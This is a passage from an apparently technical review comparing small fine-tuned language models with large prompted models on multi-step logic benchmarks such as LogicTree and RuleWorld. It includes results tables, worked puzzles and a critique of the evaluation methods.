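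The weakness is that the program checks only the final answer. On a true-or-false question, a chain of nonsense followed by a guess earns the reward half the time. The program would also have rewarded all the faulty proofs that led PaLM to right answers on ProofWriter. The content of the steps also seems to matter less than one would expect when distillation and reinforcement learning are combined. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning after distillation worked about equally well whether or not the distilled chains were correct, which suggests that the model had mainly learned the form of long reasoning.

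The two methods may also change a model differently. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning strengthens abilities a model already has, while training on written solutions tends to replace old skills with new ones and lowers scores on tests of knowledge. The evidence is preliminary. Freezing parts of the network to prevent these losses helped on one test and hurt on others.

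### LogicTree: 7 billion parameters against DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini

He, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, tried reinforcement learning on logic puzzles. Their puzzle generator combines seven standard rules of inference into a tree up to eight levels deep, then replaces the variables with unrelated everyday statements so that general knowledge can't help. Here is a short puzzle in that style.

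> 1. If coral reefs need light, then olive oil is good for frying.
>
> 2. If olive oil is good for frying, then zinc oxide blocks sunlight.
>
> 3. Either this animal's mouth is on top of its body or coral reefs need light.
>
> 4. This animal's mouth isn't on top of its body.
>
> Statement to judge: It is a misconception that zinc oxide blocks sunlight.

Premises 3 and 4 imply that coral reefs need light. It follows that olive oil is good for frying, and from this that zinc oxide blocks sunlight. The statement is false. Harder puzzles also require verdicts on the intermediate conclusions, and the hardest require seven verdicts. The dataset, LogicTree, has 9,600 questions, including 8,000 for training and 800 for testing. The 100 test questions at each depth appear to consist of 20 logical structures, each filled in with five different sets of sentences.

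The model was Qwen2.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters. Training took 400 updates and about 50 hours on four graphics processors. With 16 questions per update and 16 chains per question, the model wrote roughly 100,000 chains. The reward for each chain has three parts:

- 1 point if the reply follows the required layout and −1 if it doesn't

- 2 points if every verdict is right, −1.5 if any is wrong, and −2 if there is no readable answer

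- between −1 and 1 for how much the chain helped.

The third part is the new idea, and it rewards a chain for making the right answer more likely. The program takes the log-probability that the model gives the right answer after its chain, subtracts the log-probability without any chain, and applies tanh, which squeezes the difference into the range from −1 to 1. If a chain raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9, the difference is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and the reward is 0.53. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, the reward is −0.72. The program still doesn't check whether the steps in the chain are valid.

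He and colleagues also discouraged replies of unusual length. After each round of checks, they recorded the lengths of the correct replies at each level of difficulty. A reply outside the middle 90% of these lengths counted for less in the next updates, with its weight reduced to 37% of normal at 8 tokens outside and 5% at 24.

The table gives accuracy (%) for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 7 | Depth 8 | Average, depths 1–8 |
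| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 36 | 15 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| The same model after training | 90 | 76 | 67 | 31 | 31 | 60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96 | 66 | 46 | 25 | 7 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 85 | 61 | 36 | 19 | 7 | 44 |
| o4-mini | 74 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 23 |
| o3-mini | 66 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 18 |

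The first two rows show the effect of training most clearly, because the model size and instructions stay the same while accuracy rises from 13% to 60%. The trained model also averages seven points higher than the prompted Qwen3-235B. That lead is only slightly larger than chance could produce on 800 independent questions, and these questions come in groups of five, so they are not fully independent and the lead may be due to chance. The trained model's 24-point lead at depth 8 is probably real, though it is based on only 20 logical structures.

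A puzzle apparently counts as solved only if every verdict is right, which exaggerates the gap between the models at the deepest level. If the verdicts were independent, a model would need 85% accuracy on each one to get all seven right 31% of the time, and 68% accuracy to do so 7% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues described the same effect for emergent abilities.

### Whether o4-mini answered "unknown" too often

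OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 26%, barely above the 22% of GPT-4o, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning before answering. He and colleagues attributed this to o4-mini overthinking and answering "unknown" too often. They found that when it answered "true" or "false", it was right more often than the other models. That supports the point about "unknown", but overthinking is a guess, and the prompt is a simpler explanation.

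The prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" if it can't determine the truth of a statement from the premises. It doesn't mention that "unknown" is never correct in LogicTree, because the generator makes only statements that follow from the premises or contradict them. A model that can't finish a long proof and answers "unknown" is following the instructions, but it scores zero for the whole puzzle. The trained model had 400 updates in which "unknown" always lost points, so training discouraged that answer.

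The "unknown" option could matter a lot at depth 8. A model that can prove or refute 70% of the statements gets all seven right 0.7⁷ = 8% of the time if it answers "unknown" to the rest. If it guesses instead, it is right on 85% of all the statements and gets all seven right 32% of the time. Those two figures are almost exactly the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and the trained model, respectively. This doesn't show that guessing explains the gap, since the paper singles out o4-mini, not R1, for its "unknown" answers. The same prompt without the "unknown" option would have been a much better test.

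At depth 6 the trained model answered 45% of questions correctly, but it got all five versions of a puzzle right for 7 of the 20 structures, which counts against pure guessing. If it had an independent 45% chance on every question, it would do that for about 2% of structures. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B did so for none at that depth. So the trained model responds consistently to the logical form of a puzzle, whatever the sentences are about. It may be following the logic, or it may have learned which patterns tend to go with which answers, as BERT did on SimpleLogic.

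The prompted models in the table also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. In the 2026 tests on QMFOL, newer reasoning models lost much less accuracy on long proofs.

### What the model writes, and how far the training carries over

The paper's appendix includes a slightly worrying example, a puzzle with two statements to judge and a reply apparently from the trained model. Both verdicts are right, but the reasoning is a six-item checklist with entries such as "Analyze the logical structure of the given statements" and never mentions the puzzle's content. Solving the puzzle properly involves ruling out two assumptions by contradiction, and the reply includes none of those steps.

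One reply isn't enough to judge 800. If it is typical, the model is working out the answer inside the network or recognising a pattern, rather than reasoning in writing, and it writes the checklist because similar text happened to come before right answers in training. The reward would allow this because any text that makes the right answer more likely earns credit, and the penalty on unusual lengths would not prevent it. The trained model used about 75% fewer tokens than models trained with the ordinary reward, which He and colleagues present as a gain in efficiency. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) reports that it is still unclear when written reasoning helps, and introduces a dataset of more than 23 million logic statements for studying the question.

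The training carried over only slightly to other tests.

| Test | Before training (%) | After training on LogicTree (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 12.8 | 16.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| ZebraLogic (grid puzzles) | 30.9 | 33.4 |
| PrOntoQA | 41.0 | 45.0 |

AIME has 30 problems, so the gain there is about one problem. PrOntoQA is the most informative test because its puzzles are the closest to LogicTree's and far simpler than LogicTree's hardest ones. Guessing gets 50% on PrOntoQA, and the LoGiPT models, which had trained on it, scored above 95%. A model that could chain rules eight levels deep should do better than 45%. Something else, such as the answer format, may have lowered its score, but it is hard to call this a general skill in logic.

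Lian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning is all you need*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the Countdown game, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model then beat the baselines on four of five benchmarks. Longer replies weren't better, and the model didn't always reach a right answer after seeming to notice its own mistakes.

### VibeThinker and the case for small reasoners

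The strongest results for small models are in maths and programming, where answers are easy to check and training questions are plentiful. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VibeThinker-1.5B, which cost under $8,000 to develop and beat DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME. Its successor has 3 billion parameters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, started from a small open Qwen model for writing code and combined both training methods:

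1. Stronger models wrote several solutions to each training question, and the small model learned from the ones that passed checks. A second round used only long solutions to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had got wrong at least three times in four.

2. Reinforcement learning followed, first on maths, then code, then science. It gave most weight to questions that the model got right about half the time. A further stage on maths gave slightly higher rewards to the shorter of the correct solutions.

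3. The model then trained on the best solutions that its own versions had produced during the second stage, which brought their separate skills together.

4. A last stage of reinforcement learning taught it to follow detailed instructions.

The table compares the result with those of other models. LiveCodeBench and OJBench are programming tests, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. "N/A" means the developer hasn't published the size.

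| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0 | 29.1 | 5.2 | 41.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | N/A | 91.7 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

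VibeThinker-3B also succeeded in 123 of 128 attempts at problems from programming contests held in April and May 2026, one more than GPT-5.2. Those problems were new, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that reasoning with a checkable answer consists of searching, meeting constraints, correcting errors and combining steps, which are general procedures that fit into few parameters. Broad knowledge, they argue, needs more parameters because it consists of many separate facts. If they are right, a small model should be able to match a large one on competition maths but not on GPQA-Diamond.

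Their best evidence may come from a test that gave the model extra computing time. It wrote 32 solutions to each problem, tried to refute five key claims in each, and chose the answer with the most reliable support. Extra attempts can fix a faulty derivation but can't supply a missing fact. On HMMT, another maths competition, the method raised the score from 89.3 to 95.4, more than half of the possible gain. On GPQA-Diamond, it raised the score from 70.2 to 72.9, less than a tenth of the possible gain.

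The programming results fit the hypothesis less well. VibeThinker-3B trails Gemini 3 Pro by 20 points on OJBench and 22 on GPQA-Diamond, and its gaps to the other two large models are also about the same on both tests. Under the hypothesis, the small model should have been close on OJBench, because a program can check the answers. The maths scores may be close partly because AIME has become too easy to separate the best models. Qwen3.5-4B, which is barely larger, beats VibeThinker-3B by six points on GPQA-Diamond, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model knows.

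*VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, an outside review, points out that the rivals' scores come from separate reports and leaderboards rather than one shared test. It also notes that Xu and colleagues didn't remove the stages one at a time to see which mattered. Without that test, it isn't possible to say how much of the gain came from copying stronger models and how much from reinforcement learning.

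For multi-hop inference, the hypothesis would mean that small models can handle puzzles like Nora's, because the input contains every fact, but not StrategyQA. That fits with earlier results. RoBERTa's StrategyQA score rose when Geva and colleagues supplied the relevant paragraphs, and Vompa and Tammet's small networks succeeded on SimpleLogic. But Xu and colleagues did not test logic puzzles, so the link is indirect.

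### The prompted models have had the same training

In 2022 the two sides of the comparison were easy to tell apart, because RoBERTa had been trained on the task, while PaLM had not been trained on the task or to write out its reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit that description, although it had no training on LogicTree and so counts as a prompted model there. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes how its developers trained it. They first applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, with no worked solutions, and used the result to start off the reasoning of the final model. They then trained the final model on written reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, trained it on its best outputs, and applied reinforcement learning again. The 7-billion-parameter model from He and colleagues had the same kind of training as R1, but on only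 one kind of puzzle and for 50 hours.

This kind of training now takes up much of the effort in building a large model. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning on balance uses more computing than pre-training. His example is Reflection AI's model Beam, which was pre-trained for under four weeks on 6,144 processors. Its reinforcement learning then ran for four weeks on about 10,500 processors, using at least 1.7 times as much processor time, and the model generated more than 100 million attempts. Some developers, including DeepSeek, now also use distillation to build large models, training a separate specialist for each field and then distilling the specialists into the single model they release.

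VibeThinker-3B first learned from solutions by stronger models, and LoGiPT learned from GPT-4's translations, so their scores partly reflect the abilities of the larger models that taught them.

Comparing a small trained model with a large prompted one now mostly means comparing narrow training with broad training, though the models also differ in size. The 2022 experiment would be hard to repeat in its original form. Raschka (2026) notes in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* that almost all current language models are reasoning models or have a reasoning mode. Even raw pre-trained models may no longer be a clean starting point, because developers now include reasoning examples in the later stages of pre-training. Lambert doubts that any model with almost no ability to write a chain of thought still exists, even inside the companies that build language models.

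## RuleWorld: a trained 7-billion-parameter model against GPT-5.5

Each logic puzzle so far came with its own short list of facts and rules. In a company's policies, by contrast, the same large set of rules covers every case, and most of them don't matter for any one case. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, August 2026) introduces RuleWorld, a test with this kind of rule set, and DynaRule, which adds trained parts to a 7-billion-parameter model. With 1,000 rules to search, DynaRule averaged 89%. With prompting, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 73%.

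### A shared pool of invented rules

A program generated RuleWorld's 4.94 million rules from lists of creatures, places, actions, states and possessions. The rules are unrelated to common sense or contradict it (in one, entering a forest sets a creature on fire), so a model can't guess a conclusion from general knowledge. No two rules conflict, so all questions can use the same set. Each rule is written in both English and logic notation.

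The conclusion of one rule can be the condition of another. One of the paper's examples, slightly reworded, needs four rules.

> 1. A big fox has 7 ashen frosts.
>
> 2. Anything in a celestial garden becomes deeply starving.
>
> 3. Anything deeply starving drops 3 forbidden voids.
>
> 4. Anything that loses 1 forbidden void drops 2 ashen frosts.
>
> Question: How many ashen frosts does a big fox have in a celestial garden?

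The garden makes the fox starve, so the fox loses 3 forbidden voids. Rule 4 then applies three times, and the fox loses 3 × 2 = 6 ashen frosts, which leaves 7 − 6 = 1. A prompted model answered 7 because it used only Rule 1. Yu and colleagues count each reasoning step as a hop, and the last step uses Rules 1 and 4 together, so this is a three-hop question.

The test has 11 sub-tasks, with 50 questions per sub-task in each format. Questions in one sub-task need a single rule. Questions in seven others ask up to four unrelated things at once and need two to eight rules in total. The remaining three sub-tasks have chained questions with two to four hops, and only these are multi-hop inference.

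### Rules in the attention memory

DynaRule puts the rules in the model's attention memory, usually called the KV cache, instead of writing them in the prompt or training them into the model's weights. For each token a transformer has processed, this memory holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process a new token, the model compares a third list, the query, with all the keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best.

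A separate embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, converts each rule into a key that represents the whole rule and a value that represents only its conclusion. Trained adapters, each a single matrix, then convert these into the form that the layers of Qwen2.5-7B use. Qwen2.5-7B's weights stay frozen, except for its token embedding table. The 7-billion-parameter model therefore relies on a second, slightly larger model, though that model is still far smaller than the largest competitors.

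The rest of the method is about getting the model to look at the right rules at the right time.

1. Yu and colleagues looked for the layer that concentrates its attention on the fewest rules. They measured this by entropy, which is 0 if all the attention goes to one rule and ln 100 ≈ 4.6 if it is spread evenly over 100. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was lowest at layer 23.

2. They trained the adapters on 111,200 questions with worked solutions, adding a special search marker before every step after the first. At each marker, the training raises the match between the marker's query and the keys of the rules that the step needs, and lowers the match with other rules, including those for other steps.

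3. At test time, the model first picks the 100 rules that best match the question. Whenever it writes the marker, it searches the whole pool again, and the new selection replaces the old one.

In the fox example, the words "deeply starving" appear in Rule 3 but not in the question, so a search based on the question alone is unlikely to find Rule 3. Once the model has written that the fox is deeply starving, a new search can easily find the rule.

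The training in step 2 turns match scores into probabilities. A rule with score *a* gets a probability proportional to exp(*a*/0.05), so small differences in score have a large effect on the training. For example, if the right rule scores 0.6 and its only rival scores 0.5, dividing by 0.05 turns the difference of 0.1 into 2, and the right rule gets e²/(e² + 1) = 88% of the probability. Without the division it would get 52%.

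### Scores with 1,000 rules

The table gives accuracy (%) for DynaRule and some of the prompted models. The columns for one rule and for independent rules average the two formats. The last column is an average that gives equal weight to the three kinds of question and to the two formats.

| System | One rule | Independent rules | Chains, logic notation | Chains, English | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
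| DynaRule | 99 | 98 | 71 | 72 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 | 89 | 51 | 64 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 89 | 35 | 47 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98 | 76 | 32 | 28 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 89 | 75 | 35 | 38 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73 | 51 | 26 | 33 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 71 | 43 | 11 | 3 | 40 |

The first and last rows use the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B. When prompted with the rules as text, it almost never completed a chain, so the training and the new way of supplying rules together account for a 49-point gain.

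DynaRule's lead over the large models is less certain for individual kinds of question. Each score on chains comes from about 150 questions, so chance could produce a gap of about ten points. DynaRule's lead over Sonnet 4.6 is under eight points in English and 19 points in logic notation, so only the second is probably real. Sonnet 4.6 did better on some sub-tasks, such as three-hop questions in logic notation (72% against 62.5%).

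DynaRule's 62.5% and GPT-5.5's 31.5% on that sub-task would mean 31.25 and 15.75 correct answers out of 50, which is impossible if each question is marked right or wrong. The systems may therefore not all have been tested on the same number of questions. Although the paper calls its measure "exact match", questions with independent rules are scored with partial credit, so a model that gets three of four answers right scores 0.75. Chains have only one answer and so no partial credit, which makes them look harder by comparison.

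### Finding the rules or applying them

A model can fail on RuleWorld by not finding the right rules among 1,000 or by misapplying the rules it finds. To separate these errors, Yu and colleagues gave three prompted models only the rules that each question needed. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-32B then averaged 74% to 90% over the 11 sub-tasks, compared with 46% to 67% when given 1,000 rules in logic notation. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the rules, but the models still lost 10 to 26 points through errors in applying them.

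These averages are a weak measure of chaining, since eight of the 11 sub-tasks have no chains. A model could get every chain wrong and still score 73%. The top-scoring model, at 90%, must have got at least about 63% of the chains right, even if it was perfect on the other eight sub-tasks. With 1,000 rules, none of the three models got more than 38% of the chains right.

The size of the pool mattered much less for the two strongest prompted models. The table gives average accuracy (%) over the 11 sub-tasks in logic notation.

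| System | 100 rules | 1,000 rules | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 82 | 46 | −36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81 | 67 | −14 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77 | 66 | −12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 73 | −8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85 | 80 | −5 |
| DynaRule | 98 | 91 | −7 |

GPT-5.5 answered 33% of three-hop questions correctly with 100 rules and 31.5% with 1,000. Adding 900 irrelevant rules barely changed its accuracy, so finding the relevant rules can't be its main problem with those questions.

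Selecting the right sentences was also the harder part to train in Creswell and colleagues' 2022 experiments. *Omanic* (2026) reports a related result for facts that a model has to recall. A model that answered without written steps got only about 60% of multi-hop questions right, even when it could answer each of the single-hop questions separately. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on artificial multi-hop questions made its answers more concentrated than written steps did for the model without fine-tuning. Concentrated answers can still be wrong, so this is only indirect evidence of better reasoning.

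### Searching once or at every step

The systems most similar to DynaRule help show which part of its design matters. *KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of storing outside knowledge as keys and values in a model's attention memory. *SR-KI* (2025), an earlier system by Yu, Huang and Liu, added training on which items to attend to and kept only the best 100, which it chooses once, at the start. Yu and colleagues trained both on the RuleWorld questions with the same base model. The table gives average accuracy (%) on three-hop and four-hop questions in logic notation.

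| System | 100 rules | 1,000 rules | 10,000 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KBLaM | 92 | 43 | 0 |
| SR-KI | 91 | 25 | 16 |
| DynaRule | 94 | 64 | 15 |

With 100 rules, nothing has to be left out, and all three methods do well. With 1,000, SR-KI keeps the 100 rules that best match the question, which often won't include the rules for later hops. KBLaM keeps every rule available and does better than SR-KI, but not as well as DynaRule. This is good evidence that DynaRule's advantage on chains of this size comes from searching again at each step. KBLaM's score of zero probably reflects the training more than the method, because the training never used more than 1,000 rules at a time.

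At 10,000 rules, DynaRule loses its advantage on these longer chains in logic notation but keeps some of it in English (20% against 6%). It still averages 57% overall, against 37% for SR-KI, because it does far better on the other questions. DynaRule's searches become less accurate at later steps, and a wrong rule at one step spoils the search for the next.

Repeating the search isn't enough without the training. Yu and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen2.5-7B an ordinary search tool and let it search up to four times per question. With 10,000 rules, two versions of this method scored 20% and 18%. Search tools do badly here partly because the rules refer to "A" instead of naming a creature, so they share few words with the questions. *SR-KI* reports that the right item was among its top ten results 88% of the time with 40,000 stored items, but on RuleWorld its figure was only about 43% with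 10,000 rules.

None of the large models had a search tool. Testing GPT-5.5 with one would have been a useful comparison, since people usually give such models large document collections that way. A prompt containing 10,000 rules would also have been possible. At roughly 20 tokens per rule, it would take about 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists a limit of 1,050,000.

### The prompt and the reasoning setting

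The large models were given the rules, the question and the instruction "Let's think step by step", with no solved examples. They had to infer RuleWorld's conventions from the rules alone, whereas DynaRule was trained on 111,200 worked examples.

Another of the paper's examples depends on whether "get" and "gain" mean the same thing. A duck that becomes severely depressed will "get" 2 eternal souls, and anything that "gains" 1 eternal soul will get 3 muddy livers. The duck starts with 10 livers, so the official answer is 10 + 2 × 3 = 16. A prompted model answered 10, explaining that "get" and "gain" are different words and that the rules apply strictly as written. Yu and colleagues count this as a failure to recognise equivalent words. But a literal reading is reasonable in a world of invented rules that defy common sense, and the prompt doesn't say which reading to use.

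The literal reading is even easier to defend in logic notation, where the two words are parts of different symbols. That may be why GPT-5.5, with 100 rules, got 90% of three-hop questions right in English but only 33% in logic notation. Sonnet 4.6 got at least 90% in both, so it presumably treated the words as equivalent. Another printed example has the same mismatch, which suggests it affects many chains. A sentence in the prompt about whether to treat the words as equivalent could have removed the ambiguity.

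It is also unclear how much reasoning the large models could do before they replied, because Yu and colleagues don't state a reasoning setting. The model names offer some clues, as does the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Yu and colleagues set it to 0 for every model except Qwen3-32B.

- DeepSeek V3.2 ran under the name "deepseek-chat", which is its non-thinking mode according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

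- Sonnet 4.6 probably ran without its thinking mode, because AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude on Amazon's servers, lists that mode as incompatible with a changed temperature.

- GPT-5.5 uses medium reasoning effort by default. But GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature setting only with its reasoning off, according to OpenAI documentation quoted on GitHub. If GPT-5.5 works the same way, its reasoning was off too.

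OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* advises users who turn reasoning off to ask the model to outline its steps, and this prompt did so. Even so, the models offer stronger settings than this one. DynaRule most likely beat large models that weren't using their training in long reasoning, the same kind of training that raised small models' scores on LogicTree and competition maths. How much turning reasoning on would raise the large models' RuleWorld scores is unknown, though it would probably help most on chains.

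### Rules that DynaRule had not trained on

The test questions were new to DynaRule, but training and test both drew on the same 100,235 rules. To check whether the adapters had memorised these rules, Yu and colleagues removed the correct ones from the attention memory. Accuracy fell sharply, often to zero, so the model was using the rules in its attention memory rather than recalling them from training.

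DynaRule was also tested on a separate set of rules with no further training. With 10,000 rules, its score fell from 57.0% to 50.2%. This fairly small drop means that the adapters learned something general about matching rules to questions. But the new rules probably resembled the old ones closely, with the same sentence patterns and similar vocabulary.

It isn't clear how well this test covers chains. Only 600 of the 4.94 million rules describe the effects of actions and places, and all 600 were in the training set. The longest chains, like the one about the duck, start with these rules. A set of entirely new rules would therefore have few long chains unless it included newly written rules of this type. The 50.2% is also an average over all questions, so it doesn't show results on long chains separately.

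A stricter test would use real questions instead of new rules from the same generator. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on ordinary language models in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*. They used reinforcement learning to train the models on program-generated questions about a fictional world, and the models then did significantly better on established tests about the real world. The fictional facts could not have helped, so the models must have learned something about combining facts. DynaRule's adapters have a narrower job, and Yu and colleagues tested them only on RuleWorld.

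## What the cases share, where they differ, and how the ability arises

DynaRule beat much larger models on RuleWorld after training on thousands of questions from the generator that produced the test. Most other wins for fine-tuned models came about the same way. The table gives one leading system from each side of the main comparisons, with size in parameters and accuracy in percent.

| Case | Trained model | Prompted model | Training examples | Prompted model could write steps | In-distribution | Ahead |
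| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA | RoBERTa, 0.4 billion: 63.6 | PaLM, 540 billion: 77.8 | 2,290, after three other question sets | Yes | Yes | Prompted |
| ProofWriter | LoGiPT, 13 billion: 89.5 | GPT-4, size not public: 68.1 | 41,433 | Yes | Yes | Trained |
| PrOntoQA | LoGiPT, 13 billion: 96.4 | GPT-4: 98.8 | 15,940 | Yes | Yes | Prompted, narrowly |
| FOLIO | Flan-T5, 0.8 billion: 66 | GPT-4: 68.9 | 1,001 | Yes | Yes | Too close to call |
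| DELTA, depth five | DeBERTa, 0.3 billion: 99 | GPT-4: 83 | Fewer than 192,000 | No | Yes | Trained |
| SimpleLogic, depth six | BERT, 0.1 billion: 95.5 on its own sample, 57.3 on another | Qwen3, about 30 billion: above 90 on both (all depths) | 560,000 | Yes | Only the first score | Prompted, once the sample changes |
| Facts about fictional celebrities | Gemini 1.5 Flash, fine-tuned: near 0 | The same model, facts in the prompt: near 100 | 3,600 | No | No | Prompted |
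| Age comparisons | Small transformer: 99.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 37.3 at best | All the facts and many comparisons | Yes | Yes | Trained |
| LogicTree | Qwen2.5, 7 billion: 60 | Qwen3, 235 billion: 53 | 8,000 | Yes | Yes | Trained, narrowly |
| RuleWorld | DynaRule, 7 billion plus an 8-billion encoder: 89 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, size not public: 78 | 111,200 | Yes, probably with its thinking mode off | Yes | Trained |

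A program generated the questions in all five cases where the fine-tuned model was ahead. Prompting did better on StrategyQA, where people wrote the questions and the model had to supply the facts, and on tests that required something the fine-tuning hadn't covered. FOLIO shows both patterns, since GPT-4 beat RoBERTa by 15 points on the stories based on Wikipedia and lost by 10 on those built from templates.

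Template sentences, test questions that match the training data, and large training sets mostly occur together, so the table can't show which matters most. Two results suggest that the match between training and test data matters more than the amount of training data. DeBERTa scored about 98% at depths four and five of DELTA after training on only 3,200 questions, all at depth three. BERT was trained on 560,000 SimpleLogic problems, but its accuracy dropped to 57.3% when only the sampling method changed.

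PrOntoQA is an exception, because its puzzles are as regular as ProofWriter's, though simpler, and GPT-4 still came out slightly ahead.

In another exception, narrow training did carry over to varied language. Cao and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on solutions to puzzles with no real-world content, then tested them on detective stories, claims from Twitter and Wikipedia, and other realistic questions. The largest gain was 14.6 points. They compared three kinds of puzzle: finding values that satisfy a formula (deduction), continuing a number series (induction), and working back from a goal to the facts that would explain it (abduction). They conclude that deduction transfers best, but the kind of puzzle hardly mattered for Qwen3-8B, whose best averages on the realistic tasks were 70.1% after deduction, 69.5% after induction and 69.3% after abduction.

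The prompted model dates from 2024 or earlier in seven of the ten rows. Newer models would probably change some of the results, so the table is a poor guide to which approach would perform better today. It is more useful as evidence about where the ability comes from, for which researchers have given three main explanations.

### Scale, with the prompt bringing the ability out

Wei, Wang and colleagues expressed this view in the title of their 2022 paper, which describes chain-of-thought prompting as something that "elicits" reasoning. A prompt doesn't change any weights, so whatever a model does in response to one, it could in some sense already do. Worked steps lowered the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's StrategyQA score by two points and raised the 540-billion-parameter version's by nine. On this view, the ability arrives as models grow, and the right prompt lets people see it. (Whether it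 arrives suddenly, or only looks sudden because of the scoring, is a separate dispute.)

The evidence from 2022 is good, but models of different sizes from that period were trained in broadly similar ways. Later models' training varies more, and their size predicts performance much less well. Qwen3-8B beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 by 18 points on FOLIO, and VibeThinker-3B matched models of several hundred billion parameters on competition maths.

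Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that the ability does not become steadily more reliable as a model learns from more text, which suggests that general training doesn't bring it in gradually. They tested versions of OLMo3, an open model, saved at intervals during pre-training. In one test, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the run, so a model that copies the pattern gets it wrong. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of text, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

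Another test, of multi-hop inference, prompts the model with 90 to 102 minor biographical facts about an unnamed historical figure, such as a pet's name. The model then has to answer questions like "Who is your doctor?", which requires working out who the person is and recalling another fact. The model named Adolf Hitler correctly about 90% of the time from two trillion training tokens onwards, but its accuracy on the multi-hop questions about him swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. There are only five such questions per figure, each asked 200 times, so getting one wrong can lower accuracy by 20 points. A 75-point swing still means that the model went from wrong to right, or right to wrong, on nearly all of them.

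Wen and colleagues checked several mundane explanations for the swings. Scores on ten ordinary tests were stable over the same period. The swings also appeared when they measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers, and one further training step changed almost nothing. They suggest that general methods and shallow patterns compete for space in the network, and that the most recent training text determines which prevails. In a small experiment, they continued pre-training on text chosen to favour one or the other, and the model's behaviour on one test settled in the intended direction.

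The larger version avoided the shallow pattern much more often than the 7-billion-parameter version, which followed it on some tests throughout pre-training. Scale therefore seems to make general reasoning more likely without making it dependable.

### Practice on multi-step material

A second explanation is that models learn to reason in steps from text that contains step-by-step reasoning. Some of that text is in the pre-training data, and developers add more in later training.

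Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the pre-training documents that support a model's reasoning. They used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of five million documents. Removing one document and retraining the model to see how much less likely its answer becomes would take far too much compute, so they estimated the effect mathematically. To check their estimates, they removed the documents with the largest estimated effects from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

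One study compared 40 factual questions with 40 simple maths questions, such as finding the slope between two points. The answer to a factual question often appeared in the 500 documents that most influenced the model's response (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger). The answer to a maths question almost never did, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others too, and the most influential documents often gave the formula or code for the calculation.

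This suggests that the models had learned procedures rather than stored answers. But the questions were easy and needed only a few steps, and Ruis and colleagues chose question types that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. The study doesn't show how a model learns to combine many steps, or whether a procedure learned for one kind of problem helps with another.

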